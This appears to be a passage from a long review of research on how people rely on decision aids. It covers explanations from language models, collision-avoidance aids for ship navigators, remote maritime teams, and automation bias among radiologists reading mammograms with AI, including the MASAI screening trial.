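An explanation that people cannot check may still persuade them. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people and the aid were about equally accurate. Explanations in these experiments made people more likely to follow the aid's answers, whether right or wrong. When the aid was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it. In a study by Eiband and colleagues, explanations that gave no information raised trust in a recommendation system nearly as much as real ones.

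Many favourable results are hard to interpret because people can improve simply by agreeing more often with an aid that is better than they are. Fok and Weld describe a group of experiments in which explanations improved people's decisions, but people never did better than the aid alone. The improvement may have come from understanding or from deference to the aid.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed the wider evidence by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effects are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations. A negative value means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

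| Results included | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks that created open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI when alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People with an AI did better than people without one (g = 0.64), but on average the stronger partner working alone would have done better still. The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Planning a route or a mission falls between the two, because the operator can alter the proposal as well as accept or reject it.

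Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is right. They describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

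Neither explaining the AI's answer nor showing its confidence made a significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers pay less attention to both. But their analysis did not separate explanations that people could check from those they could not. If most could not be checked, as in Fok and Weld's table, the overall average would be weak evidence about those that could. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained.

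Dividing the work differently might give better results. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average effect of 0.22 was far from statistically significant.

### Language models and their sources

The aid's mistakes in the maze experiments were always visible, because a wrong exit came with a path that went through a wall. A language model, which produces text from patterns learned in a large body of writing, can generate an argument for a false answer that is as fluent as one for a true answer. According to the title of a 2024 paper cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), language models help people verify claims except when the models are convincingly wrong.

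Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of explanations, sources and contradictions in a think-aloud study and a large experiment. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

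The result about contradictions also bears on whether a model should show its intermediate steps. If the steps conflict with one another, readers can notice the conflict, much as they can notice a line drawn through a wall. They have no such clue when the steps are false but consistent, and a long series of such steps may resemble the written directions in the maze experiments, which did not help people even though they contained all the information needed.

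Sources seem to help even though people seldom read them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), citing Kim and colleagues, notes that few participants in such experiments checked the evidence behind the links. The links may have reminded people that an answer can be wrong, or made an answer without links look weaker by comparison. Neither effect would protect someone when a link is real but the page does not support the claim.

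Finding the relevant sentence in a long document can take more effort than the answer seems worth. A tool can reduce that effort by showing the relevant passage. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested this with a system that extracts data from texts. Participants judged whether its answers were true using either the full source, a retrieved passage or an explanation written by a language model. Those with the passage judged about as well as those with the full source, and did so faster. The explanations were also quick to use, but people who had them were less likely to detect errors. This problem seemed to be worse for complex answers.

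This is similar to the contrast between a marked path and an account of the aid's reasoning. The model did not write the passage, so a reader can compare the answer with it. This check can still fail, because the tool may retrieve the wrong passage or omit a qualification from the next paragraph.

Showing how uncertain the model is can encourage or discourage checking, depending on the format. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could rely on the AI, follow links or search the internet. With a format called UQ-Relation, they reported relying on the AI about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when no uncertainty was shown. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. Another format, UQ-Output, was more useful because people consulted outside sources more when the model was wrong than when it was right.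 If checking takes a lot of effort, an aid should direct that effort to the answers that need it.

Experiments that record what people look up come closer to measuring when they check an AI's answer than experiments that record only final answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) used a browser extension to count participants' visits to other sources, and separated AI sources from the rest. The distinction matters because a search engine may now answer with an AI summary, and a person who confirms one model's claim with another's may only be repeating the error. Most of the people invited left the study on learning that they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not check as other people do.

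Checking also takes substantial time in real work with language models. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which 21 programmers spent an average of 22.4 per cent of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions from Copilot, an assistant that proposes code. They did some of this verification after accepting a suggestion. A programmer can accept code provisionally, run it and remove it if it fails, so counting accepted suggestions would overstate how much these programmers relied on the assistant. Participants in the maze experiments could not undo their choice, because choosing an exit ended the task.

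## Ship navigators and collision-avoidance aids

A navigator has less chance to undo a bad turn than a programmer has to delete a bad suggestion after running it, because a large ship responds slowly to its rudder and engine. Navigators therefore have to choose how to avoid another ship while it is still miles away, when it may be hard to tell which course is safer.

Navigators on the bridge have radar, an electronic chart and AIS, through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. A collision-avoidance aid uses much the same data to propose a change of course or speed, or to advise the navigator to carry on. In *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, for example, navigators in a full-mission simulator saw a suggested route with waypoints on the chart, next to the symbols of the approaching ships.

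The international collision regulations restrict what a good aid can propose. When two ships are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its right must give way. It should slow down or turn right to pass behind. The other ship, called the stand-on vessel, keeps its course and speed so that its movements are predictable.

### One crossing encounter

Suppose a navigator's ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, 3 nautical miles east and 3.2 nautical miles north of it, is heading west at 12 knots. The table shows how close the two ships will come to each other, assuming that ships turn instantly.

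| Own ship's action | Closest approach (nautical miles) | Minutes until then | Own ship passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its course | 0.14 | 15.5 | Just behind |
| Turns 15 degrees right | 0.71 | 13.6 | Behind |
| Turns 30 degrees right | 1.27 | 12.1 | Behind |
| Turns 30 degrees left | 1.00 | 21.4 | In front |

If the aid proposes turning 30 degrees right, the navigator can check whether a turn is needed, whether this one follows the regulations and whether the way is clear. The radar shows that the closest point of approach is only about 260 metres if neither ship acts. The other ship is on the right, so the regulations require the navigator's ship to give way and pass behind it, as the proposed turn would do. A left turn would leave a mile of clearance but take the navigator's ship in front of the other. The chart and the radar show whether a buoy, shallow water or a third ship is in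 the way of a right turn.

A small error in the data can change how the ships are predicted to pass. If the other ship is making 11 knots instead of 12, the navigator's ship will cross about 90 metres in front of it without a turn. A navigator who takes the speed from the same source as the aid will repeat the aid's mistake.

The aid may also not account for every hazard. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) prepared 70 traffic situations to test how well people can supervise such a system. In one crossing, a buoy limited how far the ship that had to give way could turn. Some of the other ships could not manoeuvre freely, for instance because they were refuelling. To keep the situations manageable, the researchers excluded bad weather, technical failures and the risk of running aground, and the navigator's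 ship was never in conflict with more than one other ship. These limits are reasonable for an experiment, but a working aid with the same limits could recommend a right turn onto a shoal. The navigator could find the shoal on the chart, but neither the chart nor the radar would show a fault in the steering gear.

The researchers also designed a radar display with three layers of information. The first shows the system's decision, with its planned track for the next 18 minutes and the letters "GW" if the plan is to give way. The second adds its analysis, marking the ship on a collision course in red and another relevant ship in orange, with a ring that shows where the navigator's ship can manoeuvre in the next six minutes. The third adds the inputs, including all the ships the system has detected, how it has classified them and whether its sensors are working.

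The first layer shows the decision because a supervisor most needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. Srivastava's Mars experiment instead showed the conditions before the recommendation. Starting with the decision saves time, but a navigator who stops at the first layer learns only what the system will do. An undetected ship or a failed sensor would be easiest to notice in the third layer.

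### Students with an imperfect aid

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested how people follow this kind of advice in two online experiments with psychology students. Each student steered a ship through 40 encounters with one other vessel. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade advised turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees to either side. Students could not change speed. A score after each encounter combined distance from the other ship, route efficiency and compliance with the regulations.

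Caskade gave each direction a penalty between 0 and 1 for safety, efficiency and compliance with the regulations, added up the penalties and recommended the direction with the lower total. Suppose a right turn gets 0.9, 0.4 and 0, or 1.3 in total, and a left turn gets 0.1, 0.1 and 1, or 1.2. Caskade would then recommend turning left, against the regulations. The researchers told students which criteria the aid used but not how it combined them. They also told students that the aid was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

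| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 72 | 56 |
| Turn recommendations that were right | 28 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Students followed right recommendations | 72% | 75.3% |
| Students followed wrong recommendations | 68% | 56.6% |
| Students chose the right direction (calculated) | 67% | 67% |
| Aid alone | 87.5% | 75% |

The calculated figures assume that a student who rejected a recommended turn made the opposite one. On that assumption, students in both experiments would have done better by always following the aid. In the second experiment, the average student rejected about six of the 24 right recommendations and between three and four of the eight wrong ones. Students could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but they still rejected more right recommendations than wrong ones.

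Neither experiment included students without an aid, so the results cannot show whether Caskade helped them. Pharmer and colleagues say only that the aid may have been slightly better than an unaided person, based on a 2020 experiment with an earlier version.

They also use the 2020 experiment to argue that transparency increased compliance. But the algorithm and the instructions changed together. Unlike the earlier Caskade, the new one took the regulations into account, and students knew this, so they had more reason to accept a left turn. Separating the two effects would have required a group that had the new algorithm without the explanation.

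The size of the increase is also unclear. Students followed 61 per cent of correct left-turn recommendations in the first experiment. For the 2020 experiment, the paper gives 48 per cent in one place and 63 per cent in another, possibly because the figures cover different sets of encounters. There was an increase only if 48 per cent is the right comparison.

### Compliance without better performance

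The paper is also inconsistent about safety. According to the discussion of the first experiment, greater compliance led to safer manoeuvres than in 2020, but according to the general discussion, the distances between ships were equivalent. Compliance could have risen without changing those distances much if the aid was only slightly better than the students. For example, if students follow the aid in six more encounters out of 100, and it is right in 80 per cent of those encounters when they would have been right in 75 per cent, they gain 0.3 correct decisions per 100 encounters.

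Conversely, two people can follow an aid equally often and make very different numbers of correct decisions, depending on which recommendations they reject, as in the Mars landing task. Performance can change even when every decision to accept or reject stays the same, because a student who follows the advice to turn right still chooses how far to turn. In the crossing encounter above, the choice between 15 and 30 degrees makes a difference of more than half a mile.

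The second experiment tested transparency by showing half of the students Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. Its confidence and accuracy were lower in difficult encounters, where left and right turns led to similar distances.

| Difficulty | Encounters | Stated confidence | Recommendations that were right | Students followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73.4% |
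| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 59% | 64.3% |

The confidence display made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Students who had it followed 76.2 per cent of right recommendations and 60.6 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 74.5 and 51.3 per cent in the other group. Following more wrong recommendations is undesirable, but with 56 students and eight wrong recommendations, the difference could easily be due to chance.

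One likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the confidence ratings differed too little between good and bad advice. Stated confidence differed by about ten points between easy and hard encounters, while accuracy differed by 41. Even in hard encounters, the aid was right more often than not, so a student with no other evidence should still have followed it. A confidence rating also does not show which of the hard recommendations are wrong. Pharmer and colleagues suggest displaying the expected distance for each possible manoeuvre instead. This would let students check the advice as the navigator could in the crossing encounter.

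Pharmer and colleagues expected students to rely on Caskade more when an encounter was hard, but students relied on it less. The researchers think that students noticed its errors in these encounters and lost trust in it. This is plausible because students got feedback every time, but the researchers asked about trust only once, at the end, so they could not observe it falling in the hard encounters. They also made the error rate rise with difficulty, so it is impossible to tell which one students were responding to.

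It is also uncertain whether catching the aid's errors improved safety. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels on the screen, depending on the advised direction, while those who rejected it passed closer, at about 21 pixels. One would expect the opposite. Caskade's definition of the best direction included passing distance, efficiency and the regulations, so wrong advice may sometimes have given a wider berth but done worse on efficiency or the regulations. Alternatively, the published table may contain an error.

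A greater passing distance is not always better, either. In the first experiment, Caskade sometimes advised students to stay on course, always correctly. Students who turned anyway passed at 69 pixels, compared with 33 for those who followed the advice, but their detour was unnecessary.

### Seventeen experiments on transparency

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. More than half were military and none was about shipping. Nine measured situation awareness, and each found that transparency either improved it or had no effect.

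Most of this evidence comes from people who monitored or supervised a machine. In six of the 17 experiments, participants responded to a machine's proposals, and only one of those six measured awareness. In that experiment, the score improved on SAGAT, which tests what people know, but not on SART, in which they rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude in their discussion that there is not enough evidence about awareness when people respond to proposals, but their abstract describes the effect as promising.

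The evidence about decisions is stronger. In three of the six experiments in which the system proposed a solution, people made better use of right proposals and rejected wrong ones more often when the system was more transparent. None of the six found a change in workload. Only two of all 17 experiments found that transparency increased workload, one of them apparently because participants had more text to read.

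How information reaches the operator seems to matter. The review describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. Operators reported better awareness when the system identified the failed equipment and gave the cause, but not when it only identified the equipment. In the third experiment, extra displays showed what an automated agent was doing throughout the plant. Awareness and workload did not change, and operators detected fewer process deviations. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. Spanish air traffic controllers also complained about looking away from their radar, which is a reason to show a ship's planned manoeuvre on the radar display.

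The review counts results rather than averaging them because the experiments reported their statistics too differently. Some experiments were small, with as few as ten participants, so a finding of "no effect" may mean only that the experiment was too small to detect one. Twelve of the 17 experiments tested students or other lay people.

### Professional navigators supervising a system

A later controlled experiment, reported in Van de Merwe's thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, addressed the shortage of professionals. Eleven navigators helped to identify what a supervisor needs to know, and five helped to develop the display. Another 34 then took part in the experiment, which examined transparency and traffic complexity. Complexity here depended on how freely the navigator's ship could manoeuvre. In a low-complexity crossing, the ship could turn in any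 direction, while in a high-complexity one, obstacles ruled out some turns.

Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. The thesis concludes that insight into an autonomous system's reasoning is important for supervising it safely. The workload result matters in practice because a radar screen with three layers of information could easily have been tiring to read.

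The navigators were supervising a system that would carry out its own manoeuvre. In a workshop before the experiment, the researchers asked navigators how they thought the system would solve each conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. A supervisor may understand a plan without noticing that it is a bad one. For example, a navigator may read that the ship will turn 12 degrees right without noticing that the turn leads into shallow water. The prepared situations did not include grounding, so they could not test whether the display would help a navigator catch that mistake.

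### Several people ashore

A remote operation centre adds staff on land who supervise ships and take over when the automation cannot handle a situation. They see radar, charts and camera images, but they cannot feel the ship roll or the engine vibrate. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, describes this as a loss of "ship sense". Railway traffic controllers face a related difficulty because their screens may not show that a train has stopped on a slope.

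Two people in such a centre might supervise the ship in the crossing encounter, one watching the traffic and the other the machinery. The aid proposes turning right, and the first operator sees plenty of room on the chart. The second has noticed that the rudder is responding slowly but does not know that a turn is planned. Both understand their own screens, and the aid has explained its proposal correctly. The team still lacks shared situation awareness because the first operator needs to know about the rudder and does not.

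Josten reviewed 51 publications from 2010 to 2025 on how teams build and maintain a common understanding in remote maritime work and comparable fields. Several report measurements or observations of people working together:

| Setting | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated submarine control room | Consoles arranged in an inward-facing circle | Less talking, a more cohesive network and more tasks completed |
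| Pairs of nuclear operators | A shared display on which both could point and mark | Better shared awareness than with a passive display |
| Ship's master and pilot | A three-dimensional briefing of the route | Better shared awareness |
| Teams flying remotely piloted aircraft | A synthetic teammate in place of a human | Poorer coordinated awareness, especially when something unexpected happened |

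None of these teams supervised autonomous ships from a remote centre. Josten acknowledges that research on teams that do this is limited, so the review also draws on research from submarines, aviation and nuclear power. Of the 51 publications, 19 dealt with maritime or distributed cognition and 12 with human-autonomy teaming or remote collaboration, but only three dealt with both. These counts are approximate because Josten screened the literature alone and could not obtain 16 of the 65 reports selected for full reading.

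The submarine results may transfer fairly well to remote operators, since a submarine crew also works from instruments without seeing the ships around it. But remote operators, unlike the crew, can't feel the vessel move, and their data may arrive late or over a poor connection. A circular layout could help them talk to one another, but it wouldn't give them the information they lack about the ship.

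Any claim that an aid's explanations help a team is still an inference from research on individuals. Pharmer's students worked alone, and van de Merwe's navigators took the role of a single supervisor. Their results suggest what one person may gain from seeing an aid's reasoning, but do not show whether that person will pass on the part a colleague needs, or whether two people who read the same explanation will make the same mistake.

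Josten also interprets two collisions as failures of team awareness. In 2017, the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald hit the container ship ACX Crystal after poor communication between the bridge and the ship's combat information centre. In 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the tanker Sola TS. Josten assumes that the frigate's bridge team had become convinced of a wrong understanding of the situation and overlooked evidence against it. Like the crew of USS Vincennes, both crews had radar and other data they could have used to correct their understanding. But nobody measured the crews' awareness at the time, and the review includes no independent test of these explanations.

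Measuring a team's awareness is harder than measuring an individual's. SAGAT can show what each operator knows when the simulation stops, but not how information moved between them. Counting messages can mislead, because the submarine crews talked less and still completed more tasks, whereas Sorensen had found that more effective teams communicated more. Josten therefore counts communication as evidence of team cognition only if it carries task-relevant information and changes what someone understands or does. In the two-operator example, researchers would have to record whether the rudder warning reached the person judging the turn early enough to change the decision.

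## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Breast-screening programmes record what each member of a small team decided, so the effect of one person's judgement on another's is easier to see than on a ship's bridge. A woman who attends screening usually has two mammograms, or breast X-rays, taken of each side. Radiologists decide whether to recall her for further tests or clear her until the next round. They find cancer in fewer than ten women per thousand screened.

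### Two readers and a consensus meeting

In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, while in the United States only one normally does, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. If both readers clear the woman, nobody looks at the images again. If either flags something suspicious, a consensus meeting or a third reader usually decides.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what a second radiologist adds without seeing the first one's decision. In 99,013 examinations, the first radiologist found 616 cancers. The second found 82 more but also recalled 530 more women who did not have cancer, or six to seven for each additional cancer. A consensus meeting can remove some of these false alarms.

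A second reader who copies the first adds less to the screening. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1.1 million women in England to compare second readings in which the first reader's decision was hidden with those in which it was visible. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6 per cent of cases if the decision was hidden and in 33.0 per cent if it was visible. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing the decision made almost no difference. A copied recall can bypass arbitration because the two readers seem to agree.

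Centres chose whether to hide the first reader's decision from the second reader, so other differences between centres may have contributed. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their decisions, and hiding the decisions cannot have caused this.

Each reader needs to understand the whole image, since either may be the only one to notice a cancer. They need shared awareness when they meet to discuss an area that at least one of them has flagged. If both miss a cancer, the case never reaches the meeting, so the readers cannot correct the error there.

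### When the radiologist sees the AI's result

Insight MMG, a commercial AI program, scores suspicious areas from 0 to 100. It draws a coloured outline on the mammogram around those scoring 10 or more and displays the highest score for each breast below the images. The radiologist makes the decision and can check the program's proposal by examining the whole image. But the outline shows only where the program found something suspicious, not why.

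A radiologist can quickly inspect an area the AI has marked, but checking an image without marks takes much longer because the radiologist has to search all of it, as they would without the AI.

How far the radiologist's assessment stays independent depends on when the AI's result appears:

| Workflow | Steps | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI from the start | The radiologist opens the image with its marks and score, then decides | None |
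| AI after a first reading | The radiologist records an opinion, sees the AI's result and may revise the opinion | Survives in the record, but the final decision may follow the AI |
| AI in place of one reader | A radiologist and the AI assess the image separately, and a flag from either sends it to the meeting | Survives until the meeting |
| AI as triage | The AI's score determines whether one or two radiologists read the image | Survives only if the AI's score and marks stay hidden |

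When radiologists rate a mammogram before seeing the AI's result, researchers can see whether they later change their opinion, but not always why. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiologists in training rated mammograms and then saw the AI's result. Some changed a rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. In those cases, they may have felt more certain without examining the image again.

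ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, tested the AI as a separate reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and cases that only the AI had flagged went to the meeting. This keeps the radiologists' first assessment independent of the AI, but those at the meeting must still decide how much weight to give its findings. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes research in which radiologists at such meetings recalled a lower proportion of these cases. The researchers suspected that radiologists underestimated the AI, but acknowledged that the signs in these images might have been less obvious.

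HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that, in a British retrospective study of 115,973 scans, using AI as the second reader raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. In practice, the gain would depend on whether radiologists at the meeting agreed to recall the women whom only the AI had flagged.

### Two readers with the same marks

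When both readers see the AI's result from the start, they can make the same mistake without seeing each other's decision. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested a complete team in this situation. Three radiologists shared the first reading, second reading and consensus discussions for 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They did this first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it.

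| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by at least one reader | 318 of 379 | 295 of 379 | 261 of 379 |
| Cancers recalled after discussion | 307 of 379 | 284 of 379 | – |
| Healthy women correctly cleared after discussion | 255 of 379 | 326 of 379 | – |

With AI, the team missed 39 cancers that it had previously found and found 16 that it had previously missed, a net loss of 23. The number of cancers flagged before the discussion also fell by 23, and the team dismissed 11 flagged cancers during the discussion in each session. The net loss therefore came from the individual readings, and the discussion could not make up for it.

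The readers rarely added a flag after seeing the AI's information, but they withdrew many. The first reader withdrew 66 flags, including 25 for women with cancer, and the second withdrew 102, including 32 for women with cancer. They were more likely to withdraw a flag when the signs were subtle.

Most of the withdrawn flags were false alarms, so the AI also helped. But the balance between benefit and harm in this experiment is a poor guide to normal screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the test and began to flag more. The radiologists who originally screened the same women had cleared 98 per cent of the healthy ones, which left far fewer false alarms for an AI to prevent. The session without AI always came first, so the experiment cannot fully separate the AI's effect from that of a second session.

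### Wrong ratings attributed to an AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) invented the AI's advice so that they could control its errors. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

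| Experience | Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Estimated accuracy on the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The supposed AI was right on 70 per cent of the 40 images. If the published rates apply to these images, as the last column assumes, the first two groups did worse than they would have by copying every rating, and the very experienced radiologists did about as well.

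Experience helped mainly when the advice was wrong. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

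All the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment cannot show how they would have rated the same images alone. The gap between the two columns therefore combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always mean a missed cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is convincing evidence that radiologists can follow wrong advice, but it does not show how often they do so at work.

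Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later experiment with brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers called it normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The experiment had only nine readers, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect who happened to take part.

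Dratsch proposed showing the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. A trial described by Sánchez suggests that teaching may not be enough. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, but those given language model advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. Because every physician had been trained, the trial cannot show whether training reduced the effect of the errors.

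### Cancers without a mark

An AI can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial system. The cases included 40 cancers, and the AI missed 14 of them. For those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error when their monitoring aid did not announce an event.

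False marks did less harm. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 per cent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. The AI had given its marks scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. These low scores may have reassured the readers, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw a definite category.

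Eye-tracking showed that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixated on the image 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the drop in detection, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Readers may also have looked at a suspicious area and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and that their accuracy improved. Searching this way would save radiologists time when the AI has marked the cancer, but would make them miss a cancer that it has not marked.

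A second reader gives less protection if both readers see the same unmarked image. Suppose each reader finds 71 per cent of the cancers the AI misses, and their errors are otherwise independent. Together they would miss about 8 in 100 of those cancers. If each finds only 39 per cent, together they would miss about 37 in 100, and those cases would never reach the meeting.

The cancers that an AI misses may also be hard for radiologists to find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that an AI gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening but only 44.5 per cent of those that appeared between screening rounds. Its errors were therefore correlated with the radiologists', although it gave its highest score to many cancers that screening had not found.

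### The MASAI trial

In the MASAI screening trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, another commercial AI. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

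The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, gives the planned size of the high-risk group as about 10 per cent of the women. Radiologists were to recall those with the highest 1 per cent of risk by default, except for obvious false positives. For this small group, a radiologist therefore needed a reason to overrule the AI but not to agree with it. The registration does not specify whether readers had to form an opinion before looking at the AI's marks.

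*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman has been cleared and before her next screening, or within two years of her last screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
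|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls without cancer (calculated) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported programme found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. This is much stronger evidence about practice than the experiments, because the women were ordinary screening participants and the radiologists' decisions affected their care.

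The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20 per cent. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which met that standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, far more than the reduction in interval cancers. Even a 35 per cent reduction, the favourable end of the statistical interval, would mean only about 33 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may have spared some women serious illness, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Sensitivity is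 also higher partly because it counts every additional cancer found at screening as a success. Sánchez notes that none of the published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### How totals can hide a reader's errors

The results of MASAI and the experiments can both be correct because the AI's advice was wrong in very different proportions of cases. Suppose the AI marks 90 of 100 cancers. Without it, radiologists would find 75 per cent of those 90 and 71 per cent of the other ten, or about 75 in total. With it, they would find 85 per cent of the 90 but only 39 per cent of the ten, or about 80 in total.

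The programme finds nearly six more cancers, although its radiologists overlook three that they would have found unaided. The 71 and 39 per cent come from Taib's experiment, and the other figures are invented. At these rates, the AI would do more harm than good if it missed more than about 24 per cent of cancers. It missed 35 per cent in Taib's test set, which the researchers had deliberately filled with errors.

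MASAI's totals cannot show whether such losses occurred. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of giving high-risk cases a second reading, because it changed both the number of readers and what they saw. A programme with good results may still become less safe if the AI's performance deteriorates. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial on Taib's experiment by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook a change after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

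### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Radiologists can catch a cancer that the AI missed only if they can still find cancers without help. The most direct evidence that regular AI use might weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the video.

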